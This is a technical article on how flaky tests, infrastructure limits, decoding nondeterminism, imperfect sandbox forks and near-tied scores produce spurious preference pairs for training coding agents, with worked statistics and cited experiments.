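Silva and colleagues suggest restricting resources to find flaky tests more efficiently. Doing the same during the three-rerun filter could raise its chance of catching this test from 2% with ample resources to 59% with a tenth of a core. However, the filter would then also reject tests that are reliable on the machines the pipeline uses.

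Agents need more from a machine than tests alone, because they install packages, compile programs and start other processes. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports an experiment with Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks for agents. Anthropic had noticed that its scores didn't match the public leaderboard and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors.

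The cause was how its system enforced memory limits. Each task ran in a container, an isolated environment with its own share of the machine. A container has a guaranteed amount of memory and a hard limit, and the system stops it immediately if it exceeds that limit. Anthropic had set both to the amount the benchmark recommends, so even a brief spike in memory use could end a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

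Anthropic then compared six settings, from this strict limit to no limit at all, with the same model, tasks and agent software:

| Memory and processor limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | baseline |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | no clear difference from the baseline |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points above the baseline |

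Increasing resources to as much as three times the recommended amount mostly prevented crashes. The success rate hardly changed, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. An infrastructure error rate of 5.8% therefore does not mean that 5.8% of runs were false failures. Beyond three times the recommended amount, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while the error rate fell by only 1.6. Even if every avoided error had become a success, more than 2 points of the gain would remain unexplained. The extra resources also let the agent complete tasks with approaches that need a lot of memory, such as using large packages or running heavy test suites.

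The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, and giving the agent five times the usual memory raised the score by 1.54 points. These results show that the same agent can succeed or fail because of a setting that doesn't appear in its transcript. However, they are differences between whole benchmark scores, and nobody formed preference pairs from the runs.

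Load can similarly cause failures when runs have a time limit. A branch that takes nine minutes on an idle machine passes under a ten-minute limit, but fails if other jobs slow the machine by a fifth. The model may also respond more slowly at busy times. Anthropic observed that pass rates fluctuated with the time of day, probably for this reason, but did not measure the effect formally.

### Why temperature 0 doesn't make a run repeatable

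Even when a pipeline fixes its seeds, test order and memory limits, runs from the same starting point can differ because the model's output varies. This can happen even at temperature 0, which means greedy decoding. Greedy decoding is deterministic in theory, but the computed probabilities of the possible next tokens can vary between runs.

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. In double precision, $(10^{16} + 1) - 10^{16}$ gives 0, while $(10^{16} - 10^{16}) + 1$ gives 1. A language model computes each token from many sums, which the hardware splits into parts and processes in parallel. How it splits them can depend on the type of chip and on the batch, the group of requests that the server handles together. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different token probabilities when it is batched with different requests.

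The difference is usually too small to matter, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one ranks higher. Every later token is then generated from different text. Agents generate many tokens, so they have many opportunities to diverge. If we assume, for illustration, that this happens to one token in 10,000, a run of 10,000 tokens has a 63% chance of diverging.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* measured the combined result. The study covers 60,000 runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with three models and two scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and feeds back the results. Each combination ran ten times at the model's usual temperature and ten times at temperature 0. Depending on the combination, the best and worst of ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. With one of the scaffolds, R2E-Gym, the mean scores and standard deviations were as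 follows:

| Model | Usual temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

Temperature 0 didn't reduce the variation for any of the three models. Runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. These tokens include tool output as well as the model's own text, so the divergence could come from rounding or, for example, from a tool that prints the current time.

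A standard deviation of 1.5 points seems small, but it implies considerable variation on single tasks. If the agent solves task $i$ with probability $p_i$, two runs disagree on that task with probability $2p_i(1-p_i)$. Provided that the results of different tasks are independent, the average rate of disagreement over $N$ tasks follows from the standard deviation $s$ of the score:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} 2p_i(1-p_i) = 2Ns^2$$

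With $N$ = 500 and $s$ = 0.015, two supposedly deterministic runs of DeepSWE-preview would disagree on about 22% of the tasks. This estimate is rough because ten runs don't determine $s$ precisely, and a problem that affected a whole run, such as a slow server, would increase $s$. Still, a pipeline that forks near the start of a task and compares two equally good decisions might form spurious pairs at a similar rate, even with greedy continuations.

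DeepSWE-preview's score fell from 34.4% to 19.2% at temperature 0, which also shows that greedy branches can greatly misrepresent how a model performs with sampling. Devstral-2 showed no such drop, so developers would need to test their own model before relying on greedy continuations.

### When an infrastructure failure should void a comparison

Software teams commonly rerun a failed test that may be flaky and accept the result if one of the reruns passes, according to *The Vocabulary of Flaky Tests in the Context of SAP HANA* (2026). Gruber and colleagues warn that this can mask real bugs, because the fault may be in the program instead of the test.

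In the download bug example, fix A, which waits for the download, passes in 98% of runs, and fix B, which pauses for half a second, passes in 80%. If the pipeline allows two independent reruns after a failure, fix A passes almost always and fix B passes 99.2% of the time. The pairs that still form are nearly all correct, but they form in only 0.8% of comparisons instead of 21%, so the reruns remove most of the evidence that fix B is unreliable.

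Alternatively, the pipeline can void a comparison when an infrastructure failure occurs in either branch, instead of counting that branch as the loser. *REAP* applies a similar rule when it drops tests whose logs match known errors. In the earlier example with 1,000 candidate pairs, a 3% rate of false failures led to 241 preference pairs, 19% of them spurious. If all of those failures were recognisable infrastructure errors and affected incorrect results equally often, voiding would leave about 188 pairs, none of them spurious. The pipeline would lose only about six real contrasts beyond those it was already losing.

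This works well when failures strike both branches at random. It can go wrong when one branch causes its own failures. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other. Anthropic observed that some models begin by installing the standard Python packages for data science, which can exhaust the memory before they have written any code for the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library and need far less. With invented success rates, the two rules give opposite answers:

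| Approach | Runs that hit the memory limit | Correct in the remaining runs | Score if these runs count as losses | Score if they are void |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install the packages | 40% | 90% | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Use the standard library | 0% | 70% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

If running out of memory counts as a loss, 67% of the pairs favour the standard library, but if it voids the comparison, 79% favour the packages. Voiding hides how much memory the packages need, so DPO would train the model to use them even though they fail in two runs out of five under this limit. But if users have plenty of memory, counting the failures as losses would train the model to avoid a method that works better for them.

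Voiding also can't remove every effect of a tight limit. An installation may fail with an ordinary error message, and the agent may then try a worse approach and submit an incorrect solution. The log shows no infrastructure error, so the comparison isn't voided. This may partly explain why success in Anthropic's experiment rose by more than the drop in recorded errors could account for.

Timeouts are especially hard to classify because either a stalled test machine or a patch with an infinite loop can cause one. In the download example, a busy machine can stall the tests of fix A, but fix B has a real fault that appears only when the machine is busy. Discarding every result from a busy machine would therefore make the two fixes look equally good.

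It therefore seems reasonable to void a comparison only if there is evidence that the branch didn't cause the failure, such as the sandbox failing before the agent's first action or unrelated jobs on the same machine failing at the same time. If a branch exceeds its own memory or time limit, the pipeline can rerun both branches with a higher limit. Anthropic recommends setting the hard limit above the guaranteed amount. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended resources removed about two thirds of the errors without clearly raising the scores. If the winner changes when the limit does, the developer has to decide which limit better matches the machines the model will work on.

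## Branches that do not share the same starting state or outside world

Even with stable tests and machines, a label can be wrong if the two branches start from different states, or if something outside the sandbox changes between their runs. In the download example, a pipeline might test fix A while the file server is up and fix B an hour later, when the server is down. The pair would then reflect the state of the server rather than the quality of the fixes.

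### What a fair fork requires

Li and colleagues define when a restored state can stand in for the original. Let $s$ be the state at the fork, $\sigma$ the operation that saves it, and $\rho$ the operation that restores it. The fork is fair over the next $h$ actions if, for every fixed sequence $a_1, \ldots, a_h$,

$$P\big(\text{results} \mid \rho(\sigma(s)),\, a_1, \ldots, a_h\big) = P\big(\text{results} \mid s,\, a_1, \ldots, a_h\big)$$

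The definition holds the actions fixed, which excludes the agent's own randomness and leaves only the environment's. It requires each result to be equally likely in both branches. If a test fails at random in 5% of runs, it may fail in one branch and pass in the other, and the fork is still fair as long as the failure rate is 5% in both.

The equation has to hold for every sequence of actions, because a sandbox that has lost its database works normally until an action queries the database. It also holds only up to a certain number of actions. If a saved login expires after an hour, a fork may be fair for ten quick actions but not for fifty slow ones.

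If a pipeline compares the original run with a branch started from a restored copy, anything missing from the copy harms only that branch. If both branches start from restored copies, they lack the same things, so the comparison is even, but it shows which decision works better on an incomplete machine.

### What a snapshot can miss

Pipelines can save a state in several ways, which differ in how much they preserve:

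| What the pipeline saves | What it can restore | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Changes recorded by Git | Edited source files | Installed packages, caches and databases outside the repository |
| The whole file system | Every file on disk | Running programs and their memory |
| Files and process memory | Running servers and debugging sessions as well | Remote services and the far end of open connections |
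| All of this, plus a log for undoing remote changes | Remote changes that the agent made through supported operations | Changes by other users, and actions that nobody can undo |

Graviet and Shah (2026), in *Returning to Development States*, tested what happens when a restored state lacks a database. They built a task that stored its progress in a database outside the Git repository, saved the sandbox partway through, and had a new agent continue from there. The agent succeeded in four of five attempts from a full snapshot, but in none of five with only the Git changes and none of five from scratch.

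The paper is an unreviewed preprint, and Graviet works for Daytona, the company whose sandboxes the experiment used. The researchers designed the task to depend on the database, so the result doesn't show how often this happens. On another task, restoring the Git changes or replaying earlier commands was enough in all four attempts. The database was a single file on disk, so copying the file system would have preserved it too.

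Still, the experiment shows how badly an incomplete snapshot could distort a pair. If the original run keeps its database but the alternative starts with only the Git changes, success rates like these would make the original decision win every pair that forms, even if the alternative decision were better.

Restoring files without the programs that use them causes a different problem, because a running process then holds in memory file contents that no longer exist on disk (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026, *DeltaBox*). Suppose an agent tests its changes in a Python session that stays open. Python normally keeps imported code in memory, so if the pipeline restores the files but not the session, the second branch may run code from the first. Restoring only the process causes the opposite mismatch, because its memory refers to files that have since changed.

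Saving files and process memory at slightly different moments can produce a combination that never existed. *DeltaBox* therefore saves them together between two actions. When it restores them, it switches the files back before the process resumes.

Some pipelines instead rebuild a state by repeating every earlier action from the beginning. This is slow, and it only works if each action has the same effect the second time. If an action installs the latest version of a package, the rebuilt state may differ from the original.

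Open network connections are hard to copy because only one end is in the sandbox. The remote server has a record of one client, and two copies that continue the same connection can interfere with each other. Dong and colleagues avoid this by keeping the connections to the language model in a separate program, outside the process they copy.

The state of remote services is even harder to restore. In *Planarian*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared several systems for saving sandboxes and found that none saved the state of remote services. If an agent updates a remote database and writes a local report about the changes, restoring the sandbox removes the report but leaves the database changed.

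*Planarian* records how to undo each remote change. Before the agent modifies a database, it saves the affected rows, and afterwards it records which rows the command touched. To go back, it reverses the changes, starting with the latest. It rejects commands that it can't undo. The prototype handles database commands and relies on no other user changing the same data in the meantime.

Undoing a change may not restore every detail. In many databases, for example, deleting a new record doesn't reset the counter that numbers records. The second branch then creates record 1042 where the first created 1041, and a check for a particular number would score the two differently.

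The conversation is also part of the starting state. Guo and colleagues keep failed attempts in the agent's memory after restoring the environment, because this helps it recover from mistakes. In a preference pair, that memory would make the comparison unfair, since the second branch would start with a record of how the first one ended. Graviet and Shah do the opposite and give each restored sandbox an agent with no memory of the earlier work. One such agent used about 190,000 tokens over 26 steps, while a successful attempt from scratch used about 90,000 over 11. A pipeline that makes preference pairs has to restore exactly the conversation that preceded the fork.

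### How the outside world separates two branches

A perfect snapshot of the sandbox doesn't stop the rest of the world from changing. Here are some ways in which a later branch can face different conditions:

| Source | What may change between the branches |
|---|---|
| Package index | A project publishes a new release, and the later branch installs it |
| Web page | An editor removes the sentence that contains the answer |
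| Clock | Midnight passes, so "tomorrow" means a different date |
| Rate limit | The earlier branch uses most of a shared allowance of requests |
| Shared database | The earlier branch books the last free appointment |

New releases, edited pages and the passing of midnight are drift, which happens whether or not the earlier branch runs. The earlier branch causes the used-up allowance and the booked appointment, so these are interference.

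Restoring a program from a three-hour-old snapshot makes its clock jump forward by three hours, which can immediately end its login session or trigger a timeout. The original run had no such jump, so the restored branch can fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's decision.

### Why a fixed running order biases the labels

If the pipeline always runs the same candidate first, drift and interference can affect the two candidates differently every time. Say that decision A succeeds in 80% of runs and decision B in 70% when neither has to share a request allowance. They do share one, however, and whichever runs second succeeds 20 percentage points less often. If B always runs first, the expected difference in their scores is

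$$\mathbb{E}[S_A] - \mathbb{E}[S_B] = (0.80 - 0.20) - 0.70 = -0.10$$

The better decision now has the lower expected score. Assuming that the runs are otherwise independent, a single comparison gives these results:

| Arrangement | Chance that a pair forms | Share of pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| B always runs first | 46% | 61% |
| Random order | 48% | 40% |
| A separate allowance for each branch | 38% | 37% |

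Repeating the comparison in the same order only increases confidence in the wrong answer. With random order, decisions A and B run second equally often, so their average scores fall by the same amount, to 70% for A and 60% for B. A single label is still unreliable, but averages over many repetitions favour the better decision. Giving each branch its own allowance removes the interference.

It is easy to run branches in a fixed order by accident. Li and colleagues choose their forks after the original run has finished, so the original action always has the earlier run. Yuan and colleagues also complete the original run first, although their synthetic applications are less exposed to outside changes. If later runs tend to do worse in such a pipeline, the labels favour what the model already does over the alternatives.

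Later runs can also have an advantage. The first branch may leave downloaded packages in a shared cache, which lets the second finish within its time limit. The early failures that led Jha and colleagues to use warm-up runs would similarly put whichever branch ran first at a disadvantage. Whether the bias favors earlier or later branches therefore depends on the pipeline.

Running the branches at the same time reduces drift, because both encounter roughly the same package versions, web pages and outages. Some drift remains, because a branch with five turns reaches its final test long before one with forty. Running them together can also increase interference, because the branches draw on the same allowance simultaneously and may change the same records. Concurrent branches therefore need separate accounts and separate copies of any data they can change.

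Some databases can create such copies, but many services can't. If *Planarian* can undo a service's changes but can't copy its state, it blocks forked sandboxes from using that service, because a fork could interfere with the original branch. With such a service, a pipeline can run one branch, undo its changes and then run the other, choosing the order at random.

### Pairs matched across separate attempts

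Forking is easiest when the whole world is simulated. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) forks simulated conversations to find failures in customer-service agents. Before each message from the simulated customer, the software saves the conversation, the agent, the tools, the customer's instructions and the random seed. It can then change only the customer's message and continue from the same point.

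A developer can't save and restore the state of somebody else's website, so some pipelines compare separate attempts that appear to have reached the same state. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes one such pipeline for a web agent. An automatic checker marks each step as pass or fail, and the software groups steps that have the same page address, page hash and goal. Within each group, it pairs every passing action with every failing one.

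A page hash is a short code computed from the page's content. Identical content always gives the same code, and different content almost always gives a different one. An equal hash therefore tells us that the saved content of two pages is the same, but the states behind them can still differ:

- The shopping basket may be empty in one attempt and full in the other, if the page doesn't display it.
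- A form may be complete in one attempt and blank in the other, because text that a user types often doesn't appear in the page's underlying HTML.
- The agent may have read an important instruction earlier in only one of the attempts.

On a form with a required field, clicking "Submit" is right if the agent has filled in the field and wrong if it hasn't. If the hash leaves out typed text, it puts both situations in the same group. The software could then pair "Submit" from one attempt, as the chosen action, with "Submit" from another, as the rejected one. This pair would have no effect in DPO because the identical texts cancel out. But the same grouping mistake could also produce a pair that teaches the agent to prefer "Submit" to filling in the field.

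Verma's code takes the context for each pair from the passing attempt, so the rejected action is attached to a conversation in which the agent never produced it. This matters little if the action is wrong in any conversation, such as setting a priority to "Low" when the goal is "High", but it matters more if the right action depends on what happened earlier.

Pairing every pass with every failure also multiplies the checker's mistakes. If ten attempts take equally good actions on the same page and the checker wrongly fails one, the software creates nine spurious pairs.

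*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (Tang, 2026) uses looser matching for customer-service tasks. Two states count as compatible if they concern the same entity (such as a reservation) and the same type of goal, and if at least 40% of the fields known in either state are known in both. For example, if the agent knows five fields across two attempts, sharing two of them is enough.

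If no compatible state offers a different action, the software compares the two conversations message by message. It treats two messages as equal if they have the same sender role and the same first 50 characters. Two database responses that begin with the same reservation number and customer name could therefore match even if they list different flights after that.

Tang also filters pairs using the benchmark's records of correct actions, but in the published algorithm this filter applies only to pairs from the message comparison. DPO on 161 pairs raised the average reward from 0.338 to 0.355. In the airline and retail tasks, where the gain was concentrated, 40 tasks improved and 25 got worse. The pairs seem to have helped overall, but we can't tell from these results how many of them compared equal states.

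Matching can also introduce bias. An agent that misread the goal early on may be more likely both to click a particular button and to fail. If a pipeline labels actions by the final outcome, it will attribute the failure to the click, even though the earlier mistake caused it. Collecting more attempts wouldn't solve this, because agents that misread the goal would still be more likely to click the button. A true fork avoids the problem by giving both actions the same history.

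### Frozen packages and recorded responses

A pipeline can reduce drift by keeping its own copy of the outside world. Li and colleagues use a package mirror, a local copy of the package index that stays fixed from the moment a task enters the training set. Every branch that installs a given package then gets the same files, even if the package's developers have since released a new version. However, the mirror gradually falls behind the packages that users install, which risks introducing bias.

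For tests that contact web services, the researchers record every request and response while running the reference fix. During training, the software looks up each request by its HTTP method, URL and a hash of its content. If it finds a match, it returns the recorded response. Otherwise it reports an error, and the researchers exclude the task.

A recording contains responses only to the requests made while it was being recorded. Suppose the reference fix requests today's temperature in London from a weather service, and one branch instead requests the whole week's forecast, which isn't in the recording. The pipeline could return an error, but that would count against a branch that may be correct. It could contact the live service, but that would bring back the drift. Discarding the comparison would avoid a false label, but it would favour training examples that stay close to the reference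 fix.

Even a matching request can get the wrong response if earlier actions should have changed it. Suppose the recording contains a payment followed by an order status request that returns "paid". A branch that skips the payment but sends the same status request would also receive "paid", and a check that relies on that response would falsely pass. A small simulated service that tracks payments would avoid this, but somebody has to build it for each task.

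### What deliberate replay noise did to training

Li and colleagues tested how much imperfect replay harms Counterfactual Rollout Replay, their training method described earlier. The method forks a run at up to four decisions, favouring those where the model is uncertain or the action changes files. The training signal is the original run's outcome minus the alternative's, so it ranges from −1 to +1.

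The section on flaky tests gave the results for one alternative per fork, and the researchers also tried averaging two. The first two rows of the table show the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks that the trained agent solved:

| | No added noise | Noise in 5% of steps | Noise in 10% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alternative per fork | 36.2 | 35.6 | 34.8 |
| Two alternatives per fork | 36.6 | 36.0 | 35.4 |
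| Average shift in the training signal | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

With one alternative per fork, noise in 10% of steps removed half of the method's 2.8-point advantage over training without forks. But each result comes from a single training run, and in a separate comparison with the same computing budget, the method's score had a standard deviation of 0.6 points across three runs. The drop from 36.2% to 35.6% could therefore easily be chance, while the drop to 34.8% is somewhat more convincing.

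The average shift in the signal was so small that the experiment provides little evidence about a fixed running order that lowers one branch's success rate by 20 points. Li and colleagues caution that averaging more alternatives can't remove a systematic shift.

The results may not carry over to DPO either. Reinforcement learning collects new comparisons as the model changes, whereas a DPO dataset is usually fixed before training starts, so a wrong pair stays in it.

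### Checking a fork with identical actions

A pipeline can measure some of these problems by restoring the same fork twice, replaying the same recorded actions and scoring both results. Because the actions are fixed, any difference must come from the restored state, the outside world or the check. The test takes sandbox time but doesn't require the model to generate any new text.

If 9 of 200 such comparisons give different outcomes, the estimated rate is 4.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 8%. Suppose the same pipeline normally forms pairs in 20% of its comparisons. Noise in the environment and the check could then account for up to about 22% of those pairs (4.5 divided by 20). If none of the 200 comparisons differ, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%.

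Recording which replay succeeded also helps identify the cause of a difference. If the first replay succeeded in eight of the nine comparisons where the outcomes differed, running order would be a likely cause, because chance alone would produce such an uneven split only about 4% of the time. The two replays should be as far apart in time as real branches, or run concurrently if the real branches do. Otherwise the check may miss the drift or interference that affects the actual pairs.

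Comparing the tool outputs at each step can show where the difference began. It can also reveal differences that don't affect the replay's final score, such as a changed timestamp. The timestamp has no effect when the actions are fixed, but an agent that reads it may choose a different next action.

The pipeline should also compare both replays with the original run. If a snapshot leaves out a database, both replays may fail in the same way and appear consistent, even though the original run succeeded.

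## Near-ties and margin thresholds

Even if two branches start from the same state and run on stable machines, the candidates may be so similar that small variations between runs determine which one scores higher. This matters most when the check returns a number, such as a running time, instead of a pass or fail. Two numeric scores are almost never equal, so a pipeline that accepts any difference will form a pair from nearly every comparison. It can avoid many meaningless pairs by requiring a minimum outcome margin (the difference between the two scores).

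Suppose that each score is the candidate's expected score plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. (In this section, $\sigma$ is a standard deviation and not the logistic function.) Candidate A is better than candidate B by a true difference $\delta$. The noise in both scores affects the outcome margin, which therefore has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. The chance that one comparison favours the wrong candidate is

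$$\varepsilon = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. This flip rate is 24% if the true difference equals $\sigma$, 8% at $2\sigma$ and 1.7% at $3\sigma$. As the difference approaches zero, it rises to 50%. Near-ties therefore have the least reliable labels, and they are also the pairs with the least to teach about which candidate is better.

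### Deriving a threshold from the noise

If the two candidates are truly equal, the outcome margin exceeds a threshold $t$ in one direction or the other with probability

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{t}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

A threshold of $2\sigma$ lets through about 16% of true ties, rather than the 5% that people often associate with two standard deviations, because $\sigma$ describes the noise in one score and the margin contains the noise of two. Letting through only 5% of ties requires a threshold of $2.77\sigma$, and 1% requires $3.64\sigma$. If each score is the average of $m$ independent runs, $\sigma/\sqrt{m}$ replaces $\sigma$, so four runs per candidate halve the threshold.

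| True difference | Share reversed without a threshold | Chance that a pair forms at $2.77\sigma$ | Share reversed at $2.77\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5\sigma$ | 36% | 6% | 16% |
| $1\sigma$ | 24% | 11% | 3.5% |
| $2\sigma$ | 8% | 29% | 0.1% |
| $3\sigma$ | 1.7% | 56% | under 0.1% |

The 5% is the share of ties that pass the threshold, and these can make up a much larger share of the resulting pairs. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 comparisons are true ties and the other 200 have a true difference of $3\sigma$. A threshold of $2.77\sigma$ lets through 40 of the ties and 113 of the real differences, so 26% of the 153 pairs are spurious. At $2\sigma$ the share is 45%, and at $3.64\sigma$ it is 11%, but only 73 pairs remain. A developer who wants clean labels therefore needs a rough idea of how often the candidates are truly equal.

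The simplest way to find the noise level is to score each of many candidates twice. The 95th percentile of the absolute differences between the two scores is then a threshold that 5% of true ties would exceed. This works even if the noise isn't normally distributed, as when an occasional stall adds a full second to a running time.

The noise can also differ between tasks. A fixed threshold of 100 milliseconds (ms) lets through about one true tie in 2,500 for a task whose timings have a standard deviation of 20 ms, but 48% of true ties if the standard deviation is 100 ms. Nearly all the spurious pairs would come from the noisier task, so it is better to set a separate threshold for each task.

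A margin threshold can't filter pairs scored by a single pass/fail result, because the winner always beats the loser by exactly 1. Thresholds become useful when the score is a pass rate over several runs. With eight runs per candidate and a true pass rate of one half, $2.77$ standard deviations come to 0.49, so one candidate would have to pass at least four more runs than the other. Two equal candidates differ by that much 7.7% of the time, rather than 5%, because pass rates over eight runs move in steps of one eighth.

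### The trap of pairing best with worst

Many pipelines score several candidates and pair the highest scorer with the lowest. If the candidates are equal, this selects the luckiest and unluckiest runs, and the margin between them is only noise. Among eight equal candidates, the expected gap between the best and worst scores is about $2.85\sigma$, which is above the threshold of $2.77\sigma$.

| Number of equal candidates | Expected gap between best and worst | Chance that the gap exceeds $2.77\sigma$ | Threshold that only 5% exceed |
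|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.13\sigma$ | 5% | $2.77\sigma$ |
| 3 | $1.69\sigma$ | 12% | $3.31\sigma$ |
| 5 | $2.33\sigma$ | 29% | $3.86\sigma$ |
| 8 | $2.85\sigma$ | 51% | $4.29\sigma$ |
| 20 | $3.73\sigma$ | 92% | $5.01\sigma$ |

A pipeline that generates more candidates per task without changing its threshold will therefore produce more spurious pairs. To limit these, it can use the higher threshold in the last column, though this also removes more real differences. Or it can use the first scores only to select two candidates, then run both again and apply the threshold of $2.77\sigma$ to the new scores. Any luck that helped a candidate get selected doesn't carry over to an independent run, and the pipeline needs only two extra runs, however many candidates it started with.

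### Running time as a noisy score

Running time is a noisy score because the same program rarely takes exactly the same time twice. In *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained models to write fast, correct programs. They used reinforcement learning instead of DPO, but they also had to decide which of two correct programs was faster. They cite an earlier project, PIE, in which measurements of identical code showed an apparent speedup of 1.91 times.

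They model the measured duration of a program on one test as

$$d_{\text{obs}} = d_{\text{true}}\,(1 + \epsilon_{\text{mult}}) + \epsilon_{\text{add}}$$

The term $\epsilon_{\text{mult}}$ stands for slowdowns that grow with the amount of work, and $\epsilon_{\text{add}}$ for delays that don't depend on it. These delays include the time it takes to send a program to a machine, and scheduling jitter, which is variation in when the operating system runs the program. The tests in the original collection of contest problems took only 88 ms on average, so a delay of 10 to 100 ms could hide the difference between two programs.

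In a simulation, Chambon and colleagues compared pairs of programs in which one was 20% slower on average. One set-up had 35 tests that typically took 0.1 seconds each, and the other had 122 tests that took about 2.7 seconds each. The researchers tried two ways of picking the faster program. The first set a time limit and checked whether each program's slowest test stayed within it. The second compared the programs on every test and picked the one that was faster more often.

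With delays of around 100 ms on the short tests, the time limit identified the faster program only about 55% of the time, even though the researchers chose the best limit with hindsight. A stricter limit doesn't help when the noise is larger than the difference in running time. Comparing the programs test by test worked better, because delays on different tests partly cancel out. On the longer tests, both methods remained usable over a much wider range of noise. Some of that improvement came from having about 3.5 times as many tests.

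The researchers saw a similar problem with real models on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark with mostly short tests. They tested eight differently trained versions of a model, lowering the time limit in steps from 10 seconds to 0.1 seconds. All the scores fell together, and at the strictest limit they ranged only from 29.6% to 30.6%.

A time limit is not the same as an outcome margin, but a stricter margin has the same weakness on short tests. The following example assumes a fixed delay with a standard deviation of 50 ms and proportional noise of 5%. For each test, the threshold is the margin that 5% of true ties would exceed:

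| Running times of the two programs | Share reversed without a threshold | Threshold | Chance that a pair forms | Share reversed with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 s and 0.12 s | 39% | 139 ms | 6% | 21% |
| 3.0 s and 3.6 s | 0.7% | 480 ms | 69% | under 0.1% |

On the short test, the threshold discards 94% of the comparisons, and a fifth of the remaining labels are still wrong. Doubling the threshold to 280 ms would reduce the share of wrong labels to about 9%, but only about one comparison in 7,000 would produce a pair. The longer test increases the difference from 20 ms to 600 ms without increasing the fixed delay. Longer tests help only up to a point, because the proportional noise grows with the running time.

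Chambon and colleagues therefore generated tests with larger inputs. They kept a problem only if the average running times of correct human solutions had a spread of at least about 30% of the typical time. At most 3.8% of problems met this condition with the original tests, compared with 48% (1,302 of 2,723) with the new ones. In one comparison, when they trained a model on the rejected problems instead, the share of its programs that were both correct and fast enough to rank in the top 30% of human solutions was 43.5% lower in relative terms. Removing tasks on which all correct answers are nearly tied seems to help, at least for this kind of training.

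Larger inputs can also change which program is better. A program that spends half a second building an index may be the slower of the two on a list of 100 items and the faster on a list of a million. The developer has to choose inputs of the size users are likely to have.

The margin threshold depends on the machine as well as the test. When the researchers reran unchanged programs on the busy machines that also trained the model, a program's percentile rank among human solutions moved by 41.2 points on average. On a separate service that isolated each run, ranks moved by about 3 points, while strong and weak solutions were 47 points apart. If we treat the 41.2 and 3-point shifts as average differences between two runs with normal noise, the 5% threshold would be about 7 points on the isolated service. On the busy machines it would be 101 points, which exceeds the whole percentile scale,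 so no threshold would work there.

Thresholds also don't protect against drift between the two runs. Measured durations shifted by a constant 53 ms plus a proportional change between two states of the isolated service. Chambon and colleagues corrected for this shift, which raised the rank correlation between old and new timings from 0.54 to 0.96.

### Experiments on selecting pairs by margin

Several groups have tested whether pairs with wider margins make better training data, mostly using scores from reward models. These experiments show what happens when developers train on near-ties or on extreme scores. They don't directly test noise between runs, because a reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time.

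Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, sampled 200 responses to each prompt and scored them with a reward model. They selected responses at seven points of the score distribution: the lowest and highest scores, the mean, and one and two standard deviations above and below the mean. Pairing these points gave 21 combinations, and they trained four models on each with DPO. The standard deviation measures the spread of scores across different responses, not variation between repeated runs of the same candidate.

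The researchers evaluated the models with AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares each model's answers to 805 questions with those of a reference model. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the win rate, corrected for answer length, was 23.75% before training. Training on pairs in which one response was two standard deviations above the mean and the other two below ($\mu \pm 2\sigma$) raised it to 48.18%. The usual method, which pairs the best of five responses with the worst, raised it to 45.23%.

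Xiao and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with 400 responses per prompt. These are the results when the chosen response was always two standard deviations above the mean:

| Score of the rejected response | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation above the mean | 35.15% |
| At the mean | 46.79% |
| One standard deviation below the mean | 48.41% |
| Two standard deviations below the mean | 50.71% |
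| Lowest of all 400 | 39.35% |

The smallest margin, one standard deviation, gave by far the worst result. Widening it to two added almost 12 points, and widening it to four added another 4. This supports a threshold that removes near-ties, but it doesn't prove that wrong labels caused the poor result. In the first row, the rejected response is much better than average, so even a correct label trains the model to avoid a good answer.

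The last row has the widest margin and the second-worst result. Similarly, when the researchers paired the best response with the worst, the win rate rose from 45.23% with 5 responses to 46.88% with 20, then fell to 42.98% with 60 and 42.01% with 400. They attribute the decline to overfitting on outliers, since the training loss kept falling while the win rate didn't improve. Another possible reason is that the highest and lowest of 400 scores are often reward model errors, which would be bias rather than noise.

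Wide margins also worked better for image models. In *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) generated four images per prompt and scored them with a reward model, which gave six pairs. DPO on the pair with the largest margin improved the model fastest and produced the best final result. Training on the pair with the smallest margin improved it slowly, and training on all six pairs fell in between. The evidence is a graph of training progress for a single reward model, so it supports the direction of the effect better than its size.

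Chen and colleagues give an example of four images that score 0.9, 0.1, 0.07 and 0.05. Only the first is clearly better than the rest, so the three pairs that leave it out are near-ties. Standard DPO treats their labels as being as reliable as those of the other three pairs. Pairing the best image with the worst avoids these near-ties because one image stands out. If all four were about equally good, the same rule would select a near-tie.

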